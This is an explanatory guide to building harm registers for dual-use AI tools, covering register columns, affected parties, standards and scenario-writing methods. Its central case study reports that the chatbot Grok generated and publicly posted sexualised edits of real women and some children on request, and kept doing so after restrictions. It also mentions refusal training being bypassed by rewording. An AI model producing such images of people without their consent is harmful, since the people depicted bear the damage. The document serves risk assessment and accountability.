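# Harm registers for dual-use AI before release: affected parties, likelihood, severity and controls

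## What a harm register is and what it records

A harm register is a list, written by an AI tool's developer before release, of the ways the tool could hurt someone. Each row describes one harm scenario: who would do what with the tool, whom it would harm, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and which controls guard against it. The name is not standard, and people in different fields call much the same document a risk register, a hazard log, an impact assessment or a set of threat profiles. Harm registers matter most for tools with a dual-use capability, meaning an ability that helps legitimate users but can also help people who want to do harm.

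Some programs use the buildings, plants and road markings in a photograph to work out where it was taken. A reporter can use one to check that a war picture comes from the town named in its caption, and a violent man can use it to find the street his former partner has moved to. Other programs search software for security flaws, which engineers can repair and criminals can exploit. Both kinds of program can do harm while working correctly, so the developer cannot prevent this misuse by fixing a bug.

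NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains the label in the same way for large general models, by their "potential for both benefit and harm", but its formal definition is narrower. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) limits the term to broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A small photo-location program falls outside this definition but can still get someone killed. A model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with safeguards, and this part of the definition carries over to tools of any size. In a harm register too, the assessor looks at the capability first and gives credit for safeguards afterwards.

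### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is damage, such as an assault, an emptied bank account or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a potential source of harm. An AI model's ability to identify where a photograph was taken to within 200 metres is a hazard even if no one abuses it. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

Inherent risk is the risk of a scenario before any controls, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. Suppose the developer of the photo tool expects five stalking cases a year without controls, and has a control that would stop four in five. The likelihood falls from five cases a year to one, but the severity stays the same because the remaining victim is in as much danger as before. If the register gave only the residual figure, readers could not see that the expected number would return to five if the control failed.

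### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

"Risk" means something different in management than in safety, and the choice of meaning affects who appears in the register. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any organisation, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be a gain as well as a loss.

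In the stalking scenario, five cases a year are five people in danger under the Guide 51 meaning of risk. Under the ISO 31000 meaning, the company works out how those five cases would affect its own objectives. Suppose these are revenue and reputation, one case in fifty is eventually linked to the tool, and each link costs the company £200,000 in damages and lost custom. The expected loss is 5 × 1/50 × £200,000, or £20,000 a year. A control that stops four cases in five would save the company £16,000 a year. If it also drives away £60,000 of sales a year, a company that considers only these objectives will correctly calculate that it should leave the control out. The victim never bought the product and will usually never learn how her former partner found her, so nearly all of her loss is missing from the company's calculation.

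The remedies also differ. In ISO 31000, "risk treatment" includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from mitigation because neither reduces harm. For example, insurance against lawsuits lowers the company's risk without helping the victim.

ISO 31000 can cover harm to people outside an organisation, but only if the organisation includes an objective such as "no serious injury to third parties". Ziosi and colleagues keep the standard's sequence of steps but give priority to Guide 51 for the content. Many registers in ordinary business use serve a different purpose. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, treats registers of technology risks as input to a risk profile of the whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) gives the aim as stating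 risk scenarios in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". Those terms suit an executive who has to divide a budget, but a developer who borrows such a template for a pre-release harm register may need to add a column for the people harmed.

Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for settings where the main aim is to protect life and physical integrity, but much of the damage AI tools do is financial, psychological or reputational. A harm register therefore needs Guide 51's idea of risk, which centres on the people harmed, and a broader idea of harm.

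### The columns of a register

The specimen row below belongs to an imaginary photo-location service. All its figures are hypothetical.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Places an outdoor photograph to within 200 metres |
| Harm scenario | A violent former partner uploads a picture from the victim's social media account, finds her new street and goes there |
| Affected party | The person in the photograph and her household (third parties) |
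| Inherent likelihood | About 5 cases a year at 50,000 monthly users; plausible range 1 to 20 |
| Inherent severity | Very high: serious injury or death |
| Evidence | Own test: the tool placed 62 of 200 residential photographs within 200 metres. Interviews with two women's refuges. No data on how often people would try |
| Control | Only the town appears for residential streets; verified newsrooms get exact results |
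| Enforceability | Good against ordinary users of the hosted service; poor against anyone with a borrowed newsroom account; none if the model leaks |
| Residual rating | About 1 case a year; severity unchanged |
| Owner | Head of product, by name |
| Review date | Three months after release, or on the first report of a case |

Under capability, the developer records what the tool can do in tests, which may be much more than the developer advertises. One capability often needs several rows. For example, NIST notes that a criminal organisation and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, and it treats these as distinct threat profiles. A threat profile is NIST's term for a structured account of one kind of misuse.

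The harm scenario is one specific path from the capability to a harm, through someone's action or a failure. "Could help stalkers" is too vague for this column because nobody can estimate its likelihood or tell which control would interrupt it. The column also includes accidents. For example, the photo tool might place a picture in the wrong town and wrongly suggest that an innocent person was at the scene of a crime. NIST's draft covers only deliberate misuse, so a developer who followed only that draft would have no row for such accidents.

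The affected party has a separate column because the person harmed is often not the person using the tool. Likelihood and severity have separate columns because a single score could rate a rare death the same as a frequent nuisance. A likelihood such as "about five cases" also needs a period and a scale of use to be meaningful. NIST recommends giving both numerical and verbal assessments where possible and marking the uncertain parts. In the specimen, the range of 1 to 20 shows the uncertainty.

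The evidence column records which claims rest on measurement and which on judgement. In the specimen, the test supports the claim that the tool often works on residential streets, but the figure of five cases a year is a judgement. NIST suggests drawing on real data, case studies, expert opinion and experience with "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities. The column should also record the type of test, because NIST warns that a cheap early benchmark may indicate a danger that more rigorous and realistic testing does not confirm.

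The next column lists the controls, the measures that should lower the likelihood or severity. The column after it rates their enforceability, which is how well a control holds against someone who does not want to comply with it. Enforceability is why safety engineers generally prefer design changes to instructions for the user. A clause in the terms of use that forbids stalking counts as a control, but its enforceability is near zero. Technical controls can be weak too. According to NIST, models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords the request or adds some text to it. Enforceability depends just as much on how the model is released, because a developer can do very little to take back a model's weights (the files of numbers that make it up) once they are widely available.

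The developer compares the residual rating with a rule for acceptable risk, preferably one fixed in advance. In the specimen, the fall from five cases to one is based on the assumption that four in five would-be stalkers are ordinary users who cannot get around the control. A reader who doubts this can recalculate from the row. The owner is the named person responsible for the row, who needs the authority to change the control or hold back the release. The review date should be paired with an event that triggers an earlier review, so that a case reported in the second week does not wait until the third month.

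### What an auditor needs besides the rows

An outsider can check the rows in a harm register but can't judge what is missing without knowing how the developer compiled it.

The register first states which version of the tool it covers, how people can access it and which uses it considers. The specimen row applies to a hosted service, and a downloadable version would need new rows. The developer should also list the assumptions behind the ratings. For example, the photo tool's rating assumes 50,000 monthly users. If it reached 500,000 with the same habits, the five inherent cases a year would become fifty, and an auditor who can see the original assumption will notice that it no longer holds.

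The method of identification records who looked for scenarios, what they consulted and why they stopped. NIST wants developers to document how they selected their threat profiles, why they judged the coverage adequate and how they will update the list. The version history can follow the model in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code keep a changelog for their overall safety framework, with a version number, the date, and how and why they changed it. A similar changelog in a harm register lets an auditor see whether a rating fell because of new test results or because the launch was near.

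### Model cards, safety cases and incident databases

Developers publish several other documents that a newcomer could mistake for a harm register. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a model card as a short, readable document that accompanies a model and explains what the model is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card does the same for the whole product around the model. Both are written for people who will use the tool or build on it. A card for the photo tool might give its accuracy and mention that it does badly on snow, but it need not mention the woman in the photograph.

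Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat also find existing cards incomplete. They propose a "hazard-aware" card with a running record of safety flaws, each under its own identifier. This would bring cards closer to registers, but it would still record only flaws that someone has found, and in a dual-use scenario the tool may be working correctly.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A harm register lists the dangers that the argument must address, and the safety case will probably not address a scenario that is missing from the register.

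An incident database records events that have already happened, usually across many products. The incidents in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) include attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government has adopted in place of "AI", according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026).) Past incidents are good evidence for a row in a harm register, but a developer also has to fill in the register for a new capability, which has no past incidents.

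### Who asks for this work

Three current documents, all voluntary, call for something close to a harm register. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has the widest reach. ISO offers it as guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems, whatever its size or sector, so it covers even a two-person company with a photo-location tool. Several of its headings nearly match the columns above: unintended uses, directly affected parties, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and measures to address harms. It also deals with responsibilities, approval and review, and an annex gives a sample template.

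NIST's AI 800-1 guidelines concern foundation models and chiefly the companies that first develop them. They leave out smaller, domain-specific models, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many of those too. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft came out in January 2025 and comments closed that March. The guidelines are still a draft: in early December 2026, NIST's AI news listed that version and many newer documents, but no final version. NIST has continued to work on related questions, most recently with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened another draft for comment on 24 November.

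The EU Code is more closely tied to law. Signing is optional, but the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and following the Code is one way for them to comply. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. The European Commission's text defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, as Guide 51 does.

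Of the three, only ISO/IEC 42005 covers small single-purpose tools, and it is voluntary. Practice seems to lag even among developers of the most capable models. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios and that the frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature. They cite studies on the uneven adoption of model cards in the same sentence, but give no figure or source for the claim about misuse scenarios, so it is best taken as the judgement of people who have reviewed the field closely.

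## Affected parties: users, third parties and society

A harm register can easily leave out people who never use the system, such as a woman whose photograph a user uploads. The developer has its users' email addresses, complaints and payments, but usually has nothing from her. In value sensitive design, an approach that the information scientist Batya Friedman began developing in the 1990s, people who interact with a technology are its direct stakeholders, and people it affects without that contact are its indirect stakeholders. Friedman and David Hendry set out the approach in *Value Sensitive Design* (2019). An early example of neglected indirect stakeholders came from computerised medical records, whose designers had thought about the hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses who would use them but too little about the patients.

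A harm register needs finer classes than these. A girl in a faked nude photograph and the school that has to deal with its spread among pupils are both indirect stakeholders, but they suffer different harms and need different protection.

### Seven classes of affected party

Suppose a fraudster uses an image generator to make an advertisement showing a real heart specialist holding a box of herbal pills. A retired teacher sees it, buys the pills and stops taking her prescribed medicine.

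| Affected party | Identifying question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Did this person operate the tool? | A pharmacist who made an honest leaflet with the same generator and got a picture with the wrong dose on the label |
| Person represented | Did the tool depict, clone, track or profile this person? | The heart specialist |
| Target | Did someone use the tool's output to deceive or attack this person? | The retired teacher |
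| Dependant | Does the loss follow only from a harm to someone else? | Her disabled husband, whom she looks after |
| Institution | Must this organisation defend against the misuse or clean up after it? | The hospital that admits her |
| Group | Does the harm fall on people because of something they share? | Other doctors at the specialist's clinic, whose patients start to doubt them |
| Society | Would damage remain if everyone above recovered all they had lost? | People's readiness to trust medical advice they see online |

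The developer asks these questions in order about one harm at a time and stops at the first yes. In the photo-location example, a woman's former partner tracks and then attacks her. She needs only one row, because anything that prevents the tracking also prevents the attack. The fraudster belongs in the scenario column as a threat actor, someone who deliberately uses the tool to cause harm.

The term "third party" cuts across these classes. It means an affected party who neither uses the tool nor agreed to its use, and it can be hard to determine whether someone agreed. A new EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people, offers a usable standard. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and cover the particular image. By this standard, someone who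 posts a holiday photograph has agreed only to let people look at it, and a model who licenses her face for a coat catalogue is still a third party if her face is used in an underwear advertisement.

### How two published forms handle it

Clause 6.7 of ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard, covers "relevant interested parties", which the final draft divides into those directly affected and others. ISO/IEC define an interested party as a person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe itself to be affected by it. This definition is broader than a harm register needs because it includes investors who could influence the release but would not be harmed by it.

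The same draft defines misuse too narrowly for a harm register. It limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to use that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A stalker is not an intended user of a newsroom tool, so a developer who looked only for victims of this kind of misuse could miss the stalker's victims.

Microsoft's (2022) *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is closer to a working form. For each intended use of a system, the team fills in a table with ten numbered rows and three columns: stakeholders, potential benefits and potential harms. The accompanying guide has ten prompts for identifying stakeholders. Six concern direct stakeholders: end users, people whom the system evaluates, overseers, owners, builders and malicious actors. The other four concern bystanders, communities, associated parties such as family members, and regulators and civil society.

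The guide's worked example is an imaginary system that predicts how long hospital patients will stay. Microsoft counts the patients as direct stakeholders because the system makes predictions about them, whereas in value sensitive design patients were the classic example of indirect stakeholders. Microsoft tells teams not to worry much about which category a stakeholder belongs to, since the categories are meant to help them think of more people.

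A more serious weakness for dual-use tools is that the template's stakeholder table starts from an intended use, and misuse comes up only later, in a single free-text box. Suppose an image editor's intended use is "customers improve their own pictures", and a customer uses it to make a fake nude image of a woman. She does not use the editor, it does not evaluate her, and she may be nowhere near it. The guide mentions "data subjects" in passing, and a careful team could list her there, but none of the ten prompts leads to her directly. The template also has no columns for likelihood or severity, so completing it fills about half of each register row.

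### Individual, collective and societal harm

The last two classes in the table, group and society, are the easiest to confuse. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes types of harm by whose interest is set back. If police wrongly stop a Black man because their facial recognition system works badly on dark skin, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to all the people the system treats this way. Societal harm is the setback to the interest that everyone has, regardless of their colour or whether the system ever scans them, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

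On this definition, a register can often record collective harm as a number. For example, it would count 300 wrongful stops as 300 cases in the row for people the system misidentifies. The group row can then record harm to people the system did not directly affect, such as Black residents who avoid the town centre because of what happened to others.

Smuha also explains why a developer should not expect complaints to reveal societal harm after release. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, or cannot prove it. Even if they know, their own loss may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. They may also have clicked "I agree" in return for some convenience, but their consent does not protect others who bear the consequences. Smuha's example is political profiling, where data one person gives away helps a campaign manipulate another. In *Collective Societal Risks*, the Swedish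 trade agency Kommerskollegium finds a similar gap in EU law, which covers technical risks, illegal content and individual harm but not the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

### A hard case: genuine recordings that nobody believes

If fake recordings became so common that everybody doubted every recording, the fakes would no longer fool anyone. But a landlord who threatened a tenant could call her genuine recording of the threat a fake, and a tribunal might give it no weight. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that people like this landlord gain.

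The tenant belongs in a group row because she was harmed as one of the people who need a recording to prove something, along with abused spouses and reporters. She did not use an AI tool, was not depicted by one or deceived by a fake, and her loss does not follow from harm to another victim. The tribunal gets an institution row because it must now pay experts to examine recordings. The societal harm is what would remain even if every such litigant and tribunal were compensated. Landlords would still know that a recording is a weak threat, and the public would still have lost a cheap way to settle what happened.

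A separate row for society is useful because the harm it records responds to different controls. If developers made sure that everyone in a fake recording had consented to it, the rows for the people represented would be nearly empty, but the number of convincing fakes, and the doubt they cause, could keep growing. The row is useful whether or not society has interests beyond those of its members, as Smuha holds. That view is open to philosophical dispute, and the remainder may also be made up of individual losses, namely those of future tenants whose landlords have grown bolder.

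The societal row is also hard to fill in honestly. If twenty tools each produce a twentieth of the fakes, withdrawing one would probably leave the tribunal as sceptical as before. Each developer can therefore truthfully write that its own tool makes almost no difference, even though the tools together cause the harm. A better entry gives the size of the whole harm and the tool's share of the fakes, here 5 per cent. The tenant's lost case should not appear in this row, since the group row already counts it.

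### Grok on X

In the winter of 2025–26, the widely used chatbot Grok did most of its visible harm to people who had not asked it for anything. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph on X and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

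In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from that account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

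The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images over a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly 23,000. But the centre's definition was broad enough to include men and anyone in swimwear, so the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk posted on 31 December would count. Neither method could detect whether the person shown had consented. Some plainly had not. On 5 January one woman demanded the removal of an image of her, writing "I didn't give you my permission".

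X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the following week said it would stop Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website.

The best evidence for the months after that comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026). They collected 2 million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. These made up 3.05 per cent of the conversations examined,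 or 2.94 per cent without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

The difference between 41 per cent and 3 per cent does not measure the effect of X's restrictions, because the *Times* counted any sexualised image of a woman, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations with an explicit request. Their result does show that the abuse continued after the restrictions. It came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. About 81 per cent of the people depicted appeared to be women. The AI model labelled nearly a quarter as private individuals, but that figure is very rough because its labels for people's public roles were right only 52 per cent of the time in a sample the researchers checked.

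### The regulators' response and the EU ban

By late January, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, as Conger and colleagues reported. Several countries had also banned Grok by then, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case, such as *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

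The EU also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban extends beyond specialised "nudify" apps. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

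The ban had little visible effect at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day later that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. One day is too short a test, but Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in which a new American regulation did not reduce the making of such images on three forums.

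The ban, as Jarovsky quotes it, covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of a person in "sexually explicit activities". On a plain reading, a picture of a colleague in a bikini shows neither, although courts may disagree. Many of the edits that Fontana and colleagues recorded were of this milder kind, such as an opened button, a shorter hem or a changed pose. A developer that copied its harm scenarios from the list of prohibited acts would therefore leave many of the women who objected out of its register.

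### The rows a register could have held

These harms were fairly easy to foresee, because researchers had already studied nudification websites and forums for sexual deepfakes. Fontana and colleagues point out that with those older tools, an abuser had to find a program, obtain a picture, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. Grok on X reduced this to a single public reply, which changed the likelihood of the harm and the size of the audience much more than the kind of harm.

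An altered image can also harm people other than the person pictured, who need their own rows in the register. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes how Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. The rows below are a reconstruction, and xAI could have written any of them in November 2025.

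| Affected party | Harm scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adult in the photograph | A user replies to her post and asks Grok to undress her; the result appears under her own picture | About 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
| Child in the photograph | A user does the same with a picture of a child | 101 images in a sample of 20,000 |
| Family of someone who has died | A user sexualises a picture of the body | The images of Renée Good |
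| Group with a shared history | A user adds a hateful symbol to a member's photograph | The Holocaust survivor |
| Institutions | Police, regulators and child-protection hotlines must trace the images and get them removed | At least four countries opened investigations by late January |
| User | Someone asks for a revealing picture of herself in a public thread, and strangers alter it further | 57 users' requests claimed to concern themselves; no count of later alterations |
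| Society | Women stop posting photographs or withdraw from public debate | None of these studies measured it |

X's first public response addressed a different group, threat actors. Its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In the row for the adult in the photograph, the question is what she can do herself, perhaps without an account on X. An audit by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), which Fontana and colleagues cite, suggests that she could do little. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images that the auditors reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those they reported for breach of copyright.

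### Where the list stops

A list of affected parties can be extended almost indefinitely. A faked picture of a woman harms her parents as well as her, and perhaps also her employer, her therapist's other patients and the taxpayers who fund the police. A register with 400 rows would make the ten that matter hard to find. Developers can address this problem in several ways.

Microsoft advises teams to find at least one stakeholder for each prompt, to be specific, and to group those who are very similar, but it sets no maximum. The hospital example is more helpful. Its imaginary team lists nurses and administrators together because they use the predictions in the same way. It separates emergency patients from patients with scheduled operations because the system predicts less accurately for emergencies. It leaves out past patients because their data is anonymous and the running system cannot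 affect them.

These choices imply a general rule that a party gets its own row if the harm, its likelihood or the available control differs from those in the existing rows. Celebrities and private women therefore need separate rows in the Grok register, because a developer can block edits of a few thousand famous people by name or face, but this control doesn't protect private women.

That rule limits how finely a developer divides the parties, but not how far the developer follows the consequences. One option is to stop one step beyond the original victim unless the next harm is about as grave. This would include the orphaned child of a murdered woman but not her employer's recruitment costs. Another option is to drop any party whose loss falls below a set amount, but the developer must apply that amount to the party's total loss, because societal harm is often a small loss spread across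 many people. A loss of £2 each across 5 million people comes to £10 million. A third option is to stop once new contributors no longer name new parties. This works only if the contributors differ from one another, since five engineers from one office may all miss the same parties.

The rule about differences and a one-step limit are probably the most practical combination. Both are somewhat arbitrary, so the developer should list the parties it left out and give a reason for each, as the hospital team did with its past patients. Outsiders can then dispute specific omissions.

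### Who can speak for third parties

Before release, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a developer has to consult stand-ins. The closest are people who have suffered similar abuse from older tools. In interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, McGlynn and colleagues (2021, cited by Fontana and colleagues) found social rupture, isolation and a sense of existential threat as well as immediate distress. A product team could easily have listed only embarrassment. Staff at refuges and hotlines know many cases, though mainly those of people who sought help. Campaigners can be more outspoken than either group, but they need evidence, which companies may withhold. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, and Fontana and colleagues asked X for data in late 2025 and were refused.

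The ISO/IEC standards give examples of interested parties who can contribute to an assessment: research, marketing, security and legal staff and labour representatives, followed by "other relevant interested parties". A developer could satisfy this list without consulting anyone outside the company.

Some methods involve outsiders in their design. GIZ, the German development agency, designed its *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024), a method for finding harms and biases, with AI inclusion experts from sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Such experts can broaden a method's questions, but assessing each new tool still requires people who know its likely victims.

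*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses outsiders' judgements to decide which harms deserve attention first. It argues that most risk frameworks reflect the company's view and ignore the people affected. Its data comes from a public repository of AI incidents in which human annotators have labelled the harms. The paper puts the harms in order of severity without saying how much worse one level is than the next, because people rarely agree on exact scores. It then calculates how far each type of harm is concentrated in a few neighbouring levels, using a variant of the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the ranking by concentration stayed stable under changes to the severity order and added labelling errors.

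This stability supports the arithmetic, but it does not show that the annotators judged as the victims would have. Someone labelling a news report about a deepfake is in a very different position from the woman depicted in it. The method also needs past incidents, which do not yet exist for a new capability.

The case for consultation therefore rests on examples like the 75 interviews, in which affected people described harms that outsiders might have missed. It is much less certain that consultation leads to better registers or fewer victims. In a convincing test, two teams would compile registers for the same tool, only one of them with help from affected people, and later compare how many actual incidents each had foreseen. Few if any such tests seem to have been published.

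Consultation also gives third parties no power over the release. Smuha would change that by borrowing from environmental law, which faced the same difficulty with polluted air and rivers. The proposals include mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, and rights for people to get information, be heard in court and take part in public decisions about AI without first having to prove that they were personally harmed.

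## Writing harm scenarios

NIST asks developers of large general models to write misuse scenarios before training starts. Each scenario is a threat profile with four parts: the threat actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete to cause harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm. The same four parts also suit scenarios for a small tool.

The chain of tasks matters because the tool usually helps with only some of them. A burglar could use a photo-location tool to find the house where a picture of an expensive watch was taken, but he would still have to break in and sell the watch. NIST notes that other obstacles, such as limited access to physical materials, can matter much more than the model, and that the actor may already have a better tool. Once the chain is written down, an assessor can see which tasks the tool makes easier and can later assign a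 probability to each task.

### One vague entry, two scenarios

Imagine a writing assistant that copies the style of any emails a user pastes in. Its draft register contains the entry "could be used for fraud". The entry might cover the following two scenarios.

| Part | Invoice fraud | Romance fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A small gang that already has access to a builder's email account | A man working alone who writes to widows and widowers on dating sites |
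| Chain of tasks | Find a customer who is about to pay; send her new bank details in the builder's name; move the money | Set up a false profile; keep forty conversations going for months; ask for money; collect it |
| Tool's contribution | Large for the email, which sounds like the builder; none for the other tasks | Large for the conversations; some for the request; none for the profile or the collection |
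| Harm | A couple lose the £40,000 they had saved for an extension | A widow loses her savings and is too ashamed to tell her children |

These scenarios need separate rows because they call for different controls. A daily message limit would hamper the man on the dating site but not the gang, which needs only one email. The best place to stop the gang is at the payment, where a bank can check whether the account is in the builder's name. The developer does not run that check but should still record it, because the fraud will succeed more often in countries where banks do not check names.

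The prompt for a brainstorming aid in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) draws the same contrast, giving "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good entry and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one. It also keeps each risk under ten words, which suits a whiteboard note but is too short to describe a chain of tasks.

Accidents have no threat actor, so the developer can describe an ordinary user instead of the actor and a chain of events instead of the tasks. For example, a doctor pastes a colleague's letters into the assistant, the assistant copies the colleague's usual dose along with his style, and a patient takes too much of the drug.

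### Forward from capabilities, backward from harms

To work forward, a team lists what the tool can do in tests. For each ability, the team asks who would want it, what they would do with it and what could follow. Each question can have several answers, which engineers draw as branches of an event tree. In one branch for the photo tool, someone uses a single picture to find a woman's street. In another, someone uses fifty of her pictures to find her gym, her office and her child's school. The sample control for this tool would not prevent the second, because it hides exact locations only on residential streets.

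To work backward, the team starts with the harm and asks what must have happened just before it. It can organise the answers in a fishbone diagram, with the harm at one end of a line, as the fish's head, and a bone for each kind of cause. If the harm is "a violent man arrives at his former partner's new home", the bones might be the picture, the tool, his access to it and the surroundings. For the picture, the team asks who posted it. It may have been a friend or her son's football club, so letting people block searches of their own accounts would not be enough. The team keeps asking what led to each cause until it reaches something that somebody could change.

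*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working both forward and backward. Working forward can reach harms that have never happened, while working backward from real cases keeps a team's attention on what actually happens to people and can expose branches it missed. The paper lists fishbone diagrams as an aid to working forward, but they start from an effect and are better suited to looking for causes.

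To work backward, they suggest fault trees, which break an unwanted event down into combinations of causes. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) considers fault tree analysis unsuitable for AI because it belongs to a family of techniques for hardware parts that fail at random and at measured rates. AI failures come from design and training, so there is no comparable rate to enter in the tree. This is a strong objection to using fault trees to calculate probabilities, but a weaker one to drawing them to collect causes.

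A pre-mortem also works backward. The team imagines that a disaster has already happened and asks which decisions led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and looks for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. For each scenario, a register could likewise state what the developer would expect to see if it were starting to happen.

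### Guideword methods

Guidewords help a team that has run out of ideas. The best-known guideword method is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team takes one property of one section of a plant, such as the flow in a pipe, and combines it with each word on a fixed list: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. The resulting phrases, such as "no flow" and "reverse flow", describe deviations from the design. For each deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what already guards against it.

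Information flows through the photo tool much as fluid flows through pipes. A user submits a picture, the program works out a place, and the user acts on the answer. The hypothetical table below applies the seven words to that flow, along with "late", one of the words that HAZOP teams add for timing.

| Guideword and property | Deviation | Harm scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No + result | The tool finds no match for a genuine picture | An asylum official decides that a refugee's photograph of his burnt house is a fake |
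| More + pictures | One account submits 3,000 pictures overnight | A gang finds the homes of people who are posting from the beach, and burgles them |
| Less + image quality | The tool names an exact street for a blurred picture | A crowd attacks the wrong man's house |
| As well as + subject | The picture shows a passer-by as well as the user's friend | An employer learns that a member of staff was outside a fertility clinic |
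| Part of + result | The tool shows the likeliest place and omits two that are nearly as likely | A newspaper blames a massacre on the wrong army unit |
| Reverse + purpose | The user wants a picture that the tool cannot place | A trafficker crops his advertisements until the tool fails, and the police cannot find the flat |
| Other than + subject | The picture shows soldiers in the field | The enemy shells their position |
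| Late + picture | The picture is six years old | Debt collectors threaten the family who live there now |

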